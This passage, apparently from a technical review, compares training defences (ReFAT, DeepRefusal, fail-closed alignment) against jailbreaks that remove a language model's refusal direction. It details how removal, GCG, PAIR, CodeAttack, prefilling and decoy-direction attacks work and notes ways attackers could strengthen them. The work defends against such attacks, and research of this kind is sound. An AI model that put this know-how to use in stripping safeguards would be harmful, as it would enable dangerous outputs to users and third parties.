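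The model might also learn a shortcut. The loss never combines removal with a harmless request, so during training any sign that the refusal component has been removed means that the model should refuse. A model could learn to refuse whenever its activations look edited, regardless of the request. It would then resist removal attacks very well but gain little protection against jailbreak prompts. Applying the removal attack to harmless requests would expose the shortcut, because the model would refuse those too, but Yu and colleagues don't report such a test. Their results under prompt attacks, which can't edit the activations directly, suggest that a shortcut is at most part of what the model learns.

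### Subtraction or projection

The paper doesn't make clear how the removal changes an activation. The loss contains $\mathbf{H}(x)-\mathbf{R}$, which subtracts the whole difference in means, and the pseudocode does the same. But the text describes removing the refusal *direction* and says that training omits the term in the test attack's formula that resets the refusal component to the harmless mean. Without that term, the formula becomes the projection $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x}$, which zeroes the component.

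In the two-dimensional example from the background section, subtraction moves the harmful mean from $(4,1)$ to $(1,1)$, and zeroing moves it to $(0,1)$. So at a single layer, the choice between them makes little difference to a typical harmful prompt.

The difference between subtracting and zeroing could matter a great deal over many layers. The residual stream carries everything forward, so whatever training subtracts at layer 8 is still missing at layer 9. If the code subtracted a layer's direction from the running stream at every layer, the shifts would add up. Suppose every layer had the same $\mathbf{r} = (3,0)$ and added nothing of its own. The harmful mean would go from $(4,1)$ to $(1,1)$ at the first edited layer, to $(-2,1)$ at the next and to $(-71,1)$ after 25 layers. Zeroing doesn't accumulate like this, because zeroing a component that is already zero changes nothing. Training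 on activations so far from their normal range seems unlikely to have worked, so the team probably either zeroed the component or subtracted in a way that avoids the build-up, such as starting from activations saved in an unedited pass.

Yu and colleagues say that they dropped the harmless mean because computing it slowed training and improved the results only slightly. The slowdown is puzzling, since the harmless mean is already one of the two averages in the difference in means. Dropping the term also did no harm, which is a little surprising because zeroing without it had degraded performance in their early experiments. A possible reason is that training removes the direction only on harmful requests, where the model only has to refuse, so damage to its other abilities would hardly show.

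The paper is also ambiguous about which tokens ReFAT edits. It defines $\mathbf{H}(x)$ as the activations at the last token of the user's turn, which would limit the removal to one token per layer, but it also describes perturbing the representations of the harmful instruction. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every token. If ReFAT removes it at only one, the other tokens of the request keep their refusal component, and the model can learn to recover that information through attention, which is easier than refusing when the direction is removed everywhere.

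The text establishes that training edits only the harmful requests, uses a separate direction for each layer, and performs a somewhat different operation from the test attack, which does include the harmless mean. It doesn't specify whether training subtracts or zeroes, or at how many tokens.

### Models, data and test attacks

Yu and colleagues trained the chat versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless conversations, both from the data set other researchers had assembled to train circuit breakers. To discourage over-refusal, they added 150 examples from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and used Llama-3 8B's answers as the training targets for them.

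They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They went through the data only once because further passes raised the average attack success rate. With the batch size of 32 that they used for Llama-3 and Mistral, one pass takes roughly 150 to 320 updates, depending on whether the 32 examples include both kinds of request. The direction therefore changes only about 40 to 80 times during training.

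The test set had 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. The team ran the four prompt attacks from their earlier analysis (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates) and the removal attack. Three judge models scored the answers: HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 2 and a classifier from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The reported rates are averages over the three.

For comparison, the team applied refusal training, R2D2 and CAT to the same models, with the same harmless and XSTest examples. R2D2 has no result on Gemma because of memory and stability problems. For LAT, they tested only a Llama-3 8B model that other researchers had trained and released. This comparison is looser than the others because the training data differ as well as the method.

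The tuning was also uneven. Yu and colleagues tried several removal probabilities and layer ranges for ReFAT, but kept the published default settings for CAT and R2D2 after finding that small changes often severely reduced performance. They report in the appendix that they tuned on 40 AdvBench requests, but mention subsets of HarmBench and MMLU in the main text, and in neither place do they say that they kept the tuning requests out of the test set. Any overlap probably made little difference, because with 40 requests a single answer moves the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, so tuning could pick out only large improvements.

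### Results

The table gives attack success rates in percent. The "prompts" columns show the unweighted average over the four prompt attacks, calculated from Yu and colleagues' figures.

| Training | Llama-3 8B: removal | Llama-3 8B: prompts | Mistral 7B: removal | Mistral 7B: prompts | Gemma 7B: removal | Gemma 7B: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.3 | 16.6 | 85.6 | 70.9 | 92.8 | 34.8 |
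| Refusal training | 50.8 | 16.5 | 70.0 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 26.5 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 12.4 | 44.6 | 27.2 | – | – |
| CAT | 36.5 | 9.2 | 67.2 | 27.0 | 64.4 | 12.0 |
| LAT | 45.0 | 9.0 | – | – | – | – |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 9.2 |

ReFAT's biggest advantage is against the removal attack. On Llama-3 8B, it cut the attack's success rate from 53.3% to 10.4%, while the best of the other methods, CAT, reached only 36.5%. On Mistral and Gemma, ReFAT's rate was less than half that of the next best method. This is expected, because ReFAT is the only method in the table that trains against removal of the refusal direction, and the other methods mostly did not generalise to it.

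LAT also perturbs the residual stream during training, yet it lowered the rate only to 45.0%. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) suggests a reason. LAT concentrates the model's representation of refusal in fewer components, so a single vector approximates it better, and removing that vector makes a more effective attack. The study's initial hypothesis was the opposite, that LAT's noise would spread refusal out.

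The removal attack estimates its direction much as training did, using a difference in means for each layer. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competing defence and retrains ReFAT on eight other models as a baseline. It argues that this kind of robustness depends on the estimate used in training. An attacker can estimate the direction from other prompts, another layer or another token. ReFAT regularly recomputes the direction from new samples, which may give some protection against a change of prompts, but nothing in the training prepares the model for a direction taken from a different token. Yu and colleagues don't say explicitly whether their test recomputed the direction on the trained model, as a real attacker would, or reused the original model's. If they reused it, the rate of 10.4% would understate the risk.

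Against the prompt attacks on Llama-3 8B, ReFAT has a small lead, with an average attack success rate of 7.8%, compared with 9.0% for LAT and 9.2% for CAT. LAT and CAT both did better than ReFAT on GCG (9.1% and 11.8%, against 13.3%). ReFAT has the lowest average because of PAIR, which succeeded 11.5% of the time against it, compared with 16.1% for CAT and 20.7% for LAT. AutoDAN and the human-written templates are weak tests for this model, because they succeeded only 2.1% and 7.1% of the time before any extra training. With 400 requests, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the three methods are too close to rank on this model.

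ReFAT's lead is clearer on Mistral, where it averaged 18.4% against about 27% for both CAT and R2D2. On Gemma it averaged 9.2% against 12.0% for CAT. ReFAT also beat CAT on GCG in both models (16.6% against 19.9% on Mistral, and 11.6% against 14.9% on Gemma). But AutoDAN still succeeded on 28.5% of requests against the ReFAT version of Mistral, slightly more than against R2D2. On Gemma, the human-written templates worked as often after ReFAT as after refusal training (9.9%).

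The comparison with refusal training is the most informative test of the idea behind ReFAT, because the two methods use the same data and differ only in the removal of the refusal direction. Adding the removal cut the average success rate of prompt attacks by more than half in all three models, from 16.5% to 7.8% on Llama-3, from 41.6% to 18.4% on Mistral and from 26.5% to 9.2% on Gemma. None of these attacks appeared in training, so this is good evidence that training without the refusal direction helps protect against real jailbreaks. The results don't show that it protects every model better than training with the perturbations found by CAT or LAT. The practical case for ReFAT depends at least as much on its efficiency, since it achieves similar or better protection with a small fraction of their computation and little change in general ability.

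Yu and colleagues judge refusal training more harshly than their results support. They write that it often fails to improve robustness and sometimes hurts it, but it raised the attack success rate in only two of the 15 combinations of model and attack, by at most 1.2 percentage points. On Mistral it lowered the average success rate of prompt attacks by 29 percentage points, and on Gemma it more than halved the success rate of the removal attack. It had almost no effect on Llama-3 8B, probably because that model had already had so much safety training that another 5,000 refusals added little.

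With no attack, the ReFAT version of Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 7.6% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 4.9% for the version given refusal training. Half of ReFAT's training took place with the refusal direction removed, which may have made the model slightly worse at refusing when the direction is present. The other models didn't show a similar increase in harmful answers. On Gemma the two rates were almost equal (5.2% and 5.1%), and on Mistral the ReFAT rate was much lower (5.8% against 13.5%).

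All these figures come from the team that designed the method.

### How the trained model answers under removal

Yu and colleagues show a few answers that Llama-3 8B gave to AdvBench requests under the removal attack, before and after ReFAT. Without an attack, both versions gave a standard refusal. Under the attack, the original model opened with a cheerful remark about the request and then complied. The ReFAT version also opened in a light, friendly tone but then declined. When asked how to steal someone's identity, it began, "The old 'don't do this' alert!" In another answer, it gave security, ethical and legal reasons for refusing.

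Removing the refusal direction still changes the trained model's opening words, much as it does in the original model, but no longer determines what follows. This may depend on which tokens the attack edits. If it edits only the last token before the answer, the first words depend heavily on an edited activation, while later words can draw on the unedited tokens of the request and of the answer so far. The original model has those tokens too and still complies, so the ability to recover must come from the training. The paper prints only a few examples and doesn't count how often the pattern occurs.

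The pattern also affects how to read the GCG results. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the model open agreeably, on the assumption that the model will then go on to comply. If the model opens agreeably and then refuses, the search can reach its target without producing a harmful answer. Some of ReFAT's gain against GCG may come from this, in which case an attacker who optimised the suffix for the later part of the answer could do better. This can't explain the whole gain under prompt attacks, because PAIR doesn't optimise for a fixed opening. Compared with refusal training, ReFAT cut PAIR's success rate by more than half on every model except Mistral, where it fell from 43.4% to 21.8%.

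### Reported failures

The paper also shows two GCG prompts that still worked on the ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B. Both asked for help with attacks on web software. In one case, words in the suffix led the model to answer in Italian, and it apologised for any offence before supplying the code. In the other, the model answered in slangy English. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model is less likely to refuse when a prompt moves it into another language or informal English.

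They trace this to the harmless prompts used to compute the refusal direction, which came from Alpaca, a set of plain English instructions. A direction estimated from such prompts may not capture how the model represents harm in Italian, so training with that direction removed would prepare the model poorly for an attack in Italian. They propose computing the direction from more varied prompts. Their explanation doesn't quite match the method they describe, because training takes its harmless prompts from the fine-tuning data, which came from a different collection. They use Alpaca only for the analysis and the test attack. The explanation could still hold if the fine-tuning data are just as uniform.

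A simpler possibility is that the training data had too few examples of refusal in other languages and registers, regardless of which direction was removed. The remedy would then be more varied requests and refusals in the training data, and using more varied prompts to compute the direction would help little. Testing refusal training and ReFAT on translated requests would help separate the two explanations. If ReFAT's advantage shrank, the direction would be the more likely cause, and if both methods became less safe by a similar amount, the more likely cause would be the training data. Two hand-picked examples aren't enough to show which explanation is right or how common such failures are.

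## Which direction to remove, and where

ReFAT uses a different refusal direction at each layer, recomputes the directions every few steps, and removes them from a whole batch or not at all. DeepRefusal, the method Xie and colleagues present in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, instead uses one direction for every layer, chosen before training, and removes it at random layers and tokens in each forward pass. It also trains the model to refuse after its answer has begun with harmful text. On some models, DeepRefusal stopped nearly every attack tested. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputed and per-layer directions, but these gave almost no protection against the removal attack, which seems to contradict ReFAT's results.

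### One direction and two random switches

The team selects the direction much as Arditi and colleagues did. During training, they zero the component along this direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as follows:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t^{(l)} = \mathbf{h}_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h}_t^{(l)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_t^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $l$. The switch $Q_l$ turns removal on for the layer, and $M_{l,t}$ turns it on for one token within that layer. Each switch is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A token loses its refusal component only if both are 1, which happens with probability $p^2$, or 25% of the time at the team's preferred setting of $p = 0.5$.

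Zeroing the direction one time in four has a large effect, because each zeroing deletes everything that earlier layers wrote along it. Suppose each of 32 layers adds 1 unit of the refusal component to a token. Without removal, the token ends with 32 units. At $p = 0.5$, the component is reset to zero about once every four layers, and the token ends with about 3 units on average. The model can still use the direction, but later layers have to write the signal again. Xie and colleagues describe this as rebuilding refusal from a jailbroken state.

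The pseudocode goes further than the formula by applying the removal in three places per layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The notation suggests each place has its own switches. If so, a token loses some of its refusal signal in at least one place at $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$ of layers.

Random placement can also affect the request's tokens. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* reports that refusal builds up from a sparse pattern of activations at earlier layers and tokens, which often survives attacks such as GCG even when they suppress the refusal signal at the end. Editing only the last token before the answer, which is one reading of ReFAT, would therefore imitate GCG more closely. DeepRefusal can weaken the earlier signals as well, so its simulated attack may be harder to resist than a real one.

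### Training on answers that start badly

A model may refuse reliably at the start of an answer and still continue a harmful answer that someone else has begun. Xie and colleagues cite *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which found that refusals usually appear within the first 20 tokens. In their own test on 100 AdvBench requests, prefilling attacks succeeded more often as the harmful opening got longer.

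DeepRefusal therefore includes training examples in which the answer starts with the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $y'$, with $k$ drawn between 20 and 25, and the model has to continue with a refusal. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x',\, y'_{\le k};\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x;\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\big],$$

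where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, $x'$ is a harmful request, $x$ a harmless one, $y$ the desired answer and $\alpha = 0.2$. (The training data also contain harmful requests with ordinary refusals, which the printed formula leaves out.)

Both terms contain the edited activations $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, so DeepRefusal, as printed, removes the direction on harmless requests too, whereas ReFAT removes it only on harmful ones. This prevents the model from learning to refuse whenever its activations look edited, a shortcut that ReFAT leaves available. A DeepRefusal model has to distinguish harmful from harmless requests while part of its refusal signal is missing.

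### Results on four models

The team trained each model on 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 harmless conversations and 500 examples meant to limit over-refusal. They tested on 500 harmful requests, or 100 for GCG. CodeAttack, which none of the earlier comparisons included, disguises the request as a programming task. The team ran the removal attack once with the original model's refusal direction and once with a direction re-estimated on the trained model. The table shows attack success rates in percent, before and after DeepRefusal.

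| Attack | Llama-3 8B | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates | 7.0 → 0.0 | 7.6 → 0.0 | 82.8 → 1.5 | 10.6 → 0.0 |
| CodeAttack | 87.1 → 0.2 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 89.6 → 0.0 |
| GCG | 24.0 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 6.0 | 82.0 → 8.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 |
| Removal, original direction | 92.5 → 0.4 | 90.4 → 0.0 | 94.8 → 0.0 | 78.9 → 1.3 |
| Removal, own direction | 92.5 → 0.2 | 90.4 → 36.9 | – | 78.9 → 0.0 |
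| Prefilling | 86.8 → 0.4 | 30.1 → 0.0 | 95.8 → 0.2 | 17.5 → 0.0 |

For Mistral, the "original" direction comes from a version that had first gone through refusal training, probably because the released model refuses too rarely. Without any attack, the released model gave harmful answers to 36.7% of requests.

Most of these reductions are very large, but there are two clear exceptions. On Mistral, CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% after refusal training and 15.4% with circuit breakers. One possible reason for the small reduction is that Mistral often fails to recognise a harmful request inside code, so it has no sign of harm on which to base a refusal. The drop to nearly zero on Llama-2 is weak evidence about ablation, because refusal training alone had already lowered CodeAttack to 0.4%. It would also help to measure how often the trained models refuse harmless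 requests in the same code format, since refusing the format itself would produce similarly low success rates.

The other exception is the removal attack on Llama-2, which failed completely with the original direction but succeeded 36.9% of the time with the model's own direction. Training seems to have moved part of the refusal signal to a new direction, which an attacker can find and remove. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* similarly found that LAT made a model more resistant to attacks using directions taken from other models but more vulnerable to attacks using its own.

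The fresh direction isn't always the stronger attack. On Llama-3 trained with circuit breakers, removing the fresh direction succeeded only 1.2% of the time, while removing the original direction succeeded 48.0% of the time. Training had probably spoiled the estimate of the direction, while refusal still depended on the original one. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, spoil the estimate on purpose by adding a strong decoy signal that leads the attacker to remove a harmless direction. The original weights of all four models are public, so a realistic attacker can try both directions and use the one that works better.

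### Other directions and other languages

Brugere and colleagues argued that robustness to removal may depend on how the defender estimated the direction. Xie and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 with three other ways of estimating the direction. The first uses the normal vector of the plane that best separates the two groups of prompts. Removing that direction succeeded on 66.9% of requests before training and 1.3% after. The other two directions come from a method that finds several refusal directions in the same model, and the success rates for removing them fell from 90.6% and 46.8% to 0.0%. These results are good evidence that DeepRefusal's protection isn't limited to one estimate, at least on this model. The test would have been more useful on Llama-2, where removing even the standard estimate still worked after training.

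The team also tested robustness in five other languages, using 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench in each. On Llama-3, the share of requests answered harmfully fell from 22.3% to 0.2% in French, 24.1% to 0.5% in Chinese, 20.2% to 0.5% in Tamil, 29.3% to 0.5% in Marathi and 28.2% to 0.7% in Malayalam. The drop was also large on Mistral, for example from 57.3% to 4.6% in French. Across all four models and five languages, the highest rate after training was 5.9%.

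These results bear on Yu and colleagues' suggestion that ReFAT failed on an Italian prompt because its direction came from English instructions. DeepRefusal got large gains in other languages without language-specific changes. But the team didn't run refusal training on the same translations, so the gains may come from the additional refusals and have little to do with the direction. The Italian failure also involved an adversarial suffix that changed the language of the answer, which makes it a harder case than a plain translated request.

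### What each part contributes

DeepRefusal combines ablation with training on harmful prefixes, and the component tests on Llama-3 show which part stops which attack.

| Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Removal, original direction | Removal, own direction | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.8 | 62.0 | 70.8 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| With prefixes only | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
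| With ablation only | 5.2 | 50.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Ablation accounts for the resistance to the removal attack and for most of the resistance to CodeAttack. Prefilling, however, succeeds about as often after ablation training as after refusal training. Prefix training nearly eliminates successful prefilling attacks but hardly changes how often the removal attack succeeds.

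Training with either ablation or prefixes alone leaves GCG's success rate at 50%, while combining them reduces it to 2%. This is probably because a GCG suffix both suppresses the refusal direction and gets the model to open with agreement. A model trained only with ablation can refuse without the direction, but tends to continue once it has begun to agree. Prefix training alone lets the model turn back after a bad start, but only while its refusal direction is working. This explanation fits the other columns well, although the team didn't look inside the models during a GCG attack to confirm it.

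The size of the GCG effect partly reflects a poor starting point. In Xie and colleagues' tests, refusal training raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 24% to 62%, whereas in Yu and colleagues' tests the rate hardly changed (27.1% before and 28.3% after). Something in Xie and colleagues' training recipe made the model easier to attack with suffixes, and the combination of prefixes and ablation had to undo that added vulnerability first. Still, the effect is much too large to be noise. Over three random seeds, GCG succeeded 3% of the time against DeepRefusal (standard deviation 3 points) and 50% of the time against prefix training alone (standard deviation 4 points). LAT (2%) and circuit breakers (1%) did as well as DeepRefusal on this attack.

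### How often to remove the direction

The team varied $p$ from 0 to 1 on Llama-3 with prefix training in place. The table's second column is $p^2$, the chance that a given token loses its component at a given layer. The other columns are percentages of requests.

| $p$ | Chance of removal | CodeAttack | GCG | Removal, original direction | Removal, own direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
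| 0 | 0% | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 14.0 | 34.0 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.8 | 22.0 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Human-written templates fell from 4.5% at $p = 0$ to 0.0% at every other setting, and prefilling fell from 3.0% to 0.0%.

Some attacks take more ablation to stop than others. Ablating at 1% of positions cuts CodeAttack's success rate by more than two thirds. The success rate of the attack that removes the model's own direction hardly changes up to $p = 0.3$, then drops from 73.5% to 3.3% at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.3$ the model already resists removal of the original direction fairly well (11.1%), so it has learned to refuse without that direction but depends on a new one. Llama-2 shows a milder form of this pattern at $p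 = 0.5$ and might have needed a higher setting.

Over-refusal, the share of 200 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refuses, rises with $p$ from 20.0% to 49.5%. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so the early increases could be chance, but the rise above $p = 0.5$ is too large for that. Even at $p = 1$, when the model never trains with its refusal direction intact, it gave no harmful answers to requests without an attack. Constant ablation therefore leaves the model able to refuse but makes it worse at telling which requests to refuse.

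The sweep also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary. At $p = 0.5$, the figure for the removal attack with the model's own direction is 3.3% in the sweep but 0.2% in the main results, for what should be the same configuration. CodeAttack (0.0% and 0.2%) and prefilling (0.0% and 0.4%) differ slightly too. The figures may come from separate training runs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The overall conclusion still holds, but gaps of a few points between methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

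### Fixed or recomputed directions

Xie and colleagues tried two designs closer to ReFAT on Llama-3, one that used a separate direction at each layer and one that recomputed the direction during training. The results below include prefix training alone for comparison.

| Direction removed in training | CodeAttack | GCG | Removal, original direction | Removal, own direction | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
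| None | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| One, fixed | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One per layer | 6.7 | 68.0 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 0.4 |
| Recomputed | 7.5 | 14.0 | 69.3 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

Both alternatives did about as badly against the removal attack as no ablation. But ReFAT, which combines the two designs, lowered the success rate of its own removal attack on the same model from 53.3% to 10.4%.

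When the direction was recomputed, prefilling succeeded 76.2% of the time, although every other variant trained on prefixes kept it at 3% or below. Recomputing the direction shouldn't undo prefix training, so this run may have left out the prefixes by mistake. If so, the right comparison would be ablation without prefixes, where GCG succeeded 50.0% of the time. By that comparison, recomputing the direction helps against GCG (14.0%) but still does far worse against the removal attack.

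Xie and colleagues explain that recomputed directions were very unstable and rarely met the two selection criteria, inducing refusal when added and preventing it when removed. *AnchorRep* (2026) re-estimated a refusal direction on an unchanged Llama-3 8B from only 15 harmful prompts and 10 refusal templates, and got almost the same vector each time, with a cosine of 0.995 between random seeds. Its estimator is different, but this suggests that the instability comes mainly from the training or the selection step rather than from sampling noise. If the team reselected the best layer and token each time, a small change in the scores could select a quite different vector.

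The selection criteria will probably also fail when training goes well. Training aims to produce a model that keeps refusing after the direction is removed. Once the model can do that, removing any of the candidate directions will not stop it from refusing, so the search will return an arbitrary one. ReFAT avoids this problem because it uses the difference in means at every layer and applies no selection test.

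Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning doesn't clearly favour either side. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction in three models during instruction tuning and found that it drifted steadily, with the largest shift early on, for instance after one pass through the data. ReFAT and DeepRefusal both train for one pass, so a direction measured before training could well be outdated by the end. But *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took the direction from the original Llama-2 7B and built it into the weights of a version fine-tuned on medical data, at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction had appeared. This cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%. The old direction could therefore still cause refusal, even though fine-tuning can change the layer and token where it is clearest. Neither study trained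 a model under ablation, which rewards moving the refusal signal much more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning does.

### Attacks that match the training

The two teams also tested different removal attacks, which is the most promising explanation of the disagreement.

For the test attack, Xie and colleagues zeroed one direction at every layer, while Yu and colleagues used their per-layer reset. Each team's preferred method therefore trained the model on something close to the test attack. Xie and colleagues' per-layer variant, however, trained the model on per-layer removal and was tested on removal of a single direction.

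A small example shows why that could matter. Suppose the selected direction, from layer 12, is $(1,0)$, and the direction at layer 20 is $(0.6, 0.8)$. An activation of $(1,0)$ at layer 20 carries the refusal signal along the layer-12 direction. Removing the layer-20 direction turns it into

$$(1,0) - 0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.64,\,-0.48),$$

so 64% of that signal survives. A model trained this way can learn to refuse using the remainder. The single-direction attack then removes the remainder too, and the model has nothing left to use.

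Xie and colleagues' attack succeeded on 92.5% of requests against the original Llama-3, while Yu and colleagues' succeeded on 53.3%, which is consistent with the attacks differing in strength. Per-layer directions can't fully explain the gap, because Muhamed and colleagues also removed a separate direction at each layer, though by zeroing the component, and reached 85% on the same model. The reset to the harmless mean, the number of edited tokens and the choice of judge may all contribute. Results for LAT-trained versions of Llama-3 differ similarly, with 45.0% in Yu and colleagues' test and 91.0% in Xie and colleagues'.

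Muhamed and colleagues also report that ReFAT preserves refusal under their per-layer attack. This independently supports ReFAT and makes it less likely that the gentler reset explains its good score. But their attack, like ReFAT's training, uses one direction per layer, so it doesn't show how ReFAT would perform against an attacker who removes the same direction everywhere.

The setting of $p$ could be another cause. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked well for the fixed direction, and even with that direction the removal attack had a 73.5% success rate when $p$ was 0.3. A variant that needed slightly more ablation would look like a complete failure at 0.5. On a random subset of training steps, ReFAT removes its directions at all the chosen layers, so on those steps the model can't rely on any of those layers being left intact. ReFAT also trained on 5,000 harmful requests rather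 than 2,000, and used larger LoRA matrices on Llama-3 (rank 128 rather than 16), which gave the model more room to change.

### A comparison that could settle it

The cleanest experiment would train Llama-3 in four ways, ablating either one direction or one per layer, with the directions either fixed or recomputed. Each design would get its own sweep of $p$ and several training runs, with the same data, refusal wording, prefixes, edited tokens and LoRA settings throughout. Refusal wording should stay the same because *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that varied refusal openings can make refusal harder to remove from a 1-billion-parameter model, even without ablation during training.

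Each trained model would then be tested against both removal attacks, using directions from the original model and from the trained one. If per-layer training protected only against per-layer removal, the mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing would explain the dispute. If training with recomputed directions protected against neither attack at any value of $p$, Xie and colleagues would be right that these directions make poor training targets.

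Measurements during training would help to explain the outcome. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the cosine between each checkpoint's direction and the original one, and also how much refusal depends on the current direction:

$$\Delta\text{Refusal} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate with the direction removed}}{\text{refusal rate without removal}}.$$

A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests normally and 5% under removal has a $\Delta$Refusal of about 0.95, while equal refusal rates give a score of 0. The study keeps the layer and token fixed across checkpoints so that the estimate doesn't jump between locations. If the cosine fell while $\Delta$Refusal stayed high, the refusal signal would be moving to a new direction, and recomputing the direction would be worthwhile. If $\Delta$Refusal fell towards 0 while the cosine stayed high, the fixed direction would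 be enough.

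## Removing several directions in turn

A model that learns to refuse without one direction may come to depend on another, as Llama-2 7B partly did after DeepRefusal. Coalson and Hong designed fail-closed alignment to prevent this. Their method keeps a list of every refusal direction found so far and trains the model to refuse with all of them removed at once.

### Hardening and redundancy

Coalson and Hong distinguish between hardening a model's existing refusal mechanism and building several mechanisms that can each cause refusal alone. For example, suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signals along two perpendicular directions, A and B, add up to at least 3.

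| Model | Signal along A and B | After removing A | After removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 and 0 | 0, complies | 4, refuses |
| Hardened against losing A | 0 and 4 | 4, refuses | 0, complies |
| Spread | 2 and 2 | 2, complies | 2, complies |
| Redundant | 4 and 4 | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |

The spread model has two refusal directions but is still the easiest to attack, because removing either one is enough to stop it from refusing. The number of refusal directions therefore doesn't show whether a model is redundant. The redundant model is also more robust to a prompt that weakens both signals without deleting them. If a jailbreak halves every signal, the redundant model still has a total of 4 and refuses, while the other three models have 2 and comply.

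The method's name comes from engineering, where a door lock is called fail-open if it opens when the power fails and fail-closed if it stays shut. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a model with spare routes to refusal gives an attacker more routes to defeat but does not refuse by default when all of them fail.

Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary chat models are fail-open, meaning that suppressing one feature is enough to make refusal collapse even though the models encode refusal in several. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found an exception when it removed one, three and five directions from Qwen3 models of different sizes. Removing one was enough for the smaller models, but Qwen3 8B answered more than half of the harmful requests only after at least three were removed. Its ordinary training had apparently produced some redundancy, although a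 different way of estimating the directions might have found a single one whose removal weakened refusal more.

Redundancy also helps only if the routes fail against different attacks. Dung and Mai make this point about AI safety in general, where developers often combine several imperfect protections and hope that at least one holds. If three routes each fail against 20% of attacks and the failures are independent, all three fail together against only 0.8% of attacks, compared with 20% if the same attacks defeat all three. For refusal, an obvious common cause of failure is that the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful, which defeats every route that depends on that recognition.

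### The training loop

Each round of fail-closed alignment runs as follows.

1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal.
2. Add the direction to the list.
3. Give the model harmful requests, removing everything that lies in the span of the list from the residual stream at every layer and token.
4. Train the model to refuse under this removal.
5. During the same training, give the model harmless prompts with nothing removed, and penalise it for answering differently from the original model.
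6. After about 10,000 examples, return to step 1, for up to ten rounds.

The search uses refusal direction optimisation (RDO), which *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced. RDO uses gradient descent to adjust a vector, with a loss function that specifies the effects a refusal direction should have. The loss can also limit how much the vector disturbs other concepts. This limit matters more here than in the earlier methods because any side effects of removing a direction could add up over ten directions.

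In outline, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term measures how unlikely the target refusals are under the model when the listed directions are removed. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions on harmless prompts differ from the original model's. It equals 0 when the predictions match. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Coalson and Hong use 1.

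The KL term constrains the model more than ReFAT's helpful-answer term does. ReFAT rewards the model for giving one particular answer to a harmless prompt, while the KL term compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which leaves the model less freedom to change its style. Like ReFAT, however, fail-closed alignment removes directions only on harmful requests, so the model can take the same shortcut of refusing whenever its activations look edited.

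Removing ten directions from Llama-3 8B takes away only about 0.24% of the residual stream's dimensions. This leaves many other directions in which the model could rebuild refusal in each round, and a developer could not practically run enough rounds to remove them all.

### Removing a span

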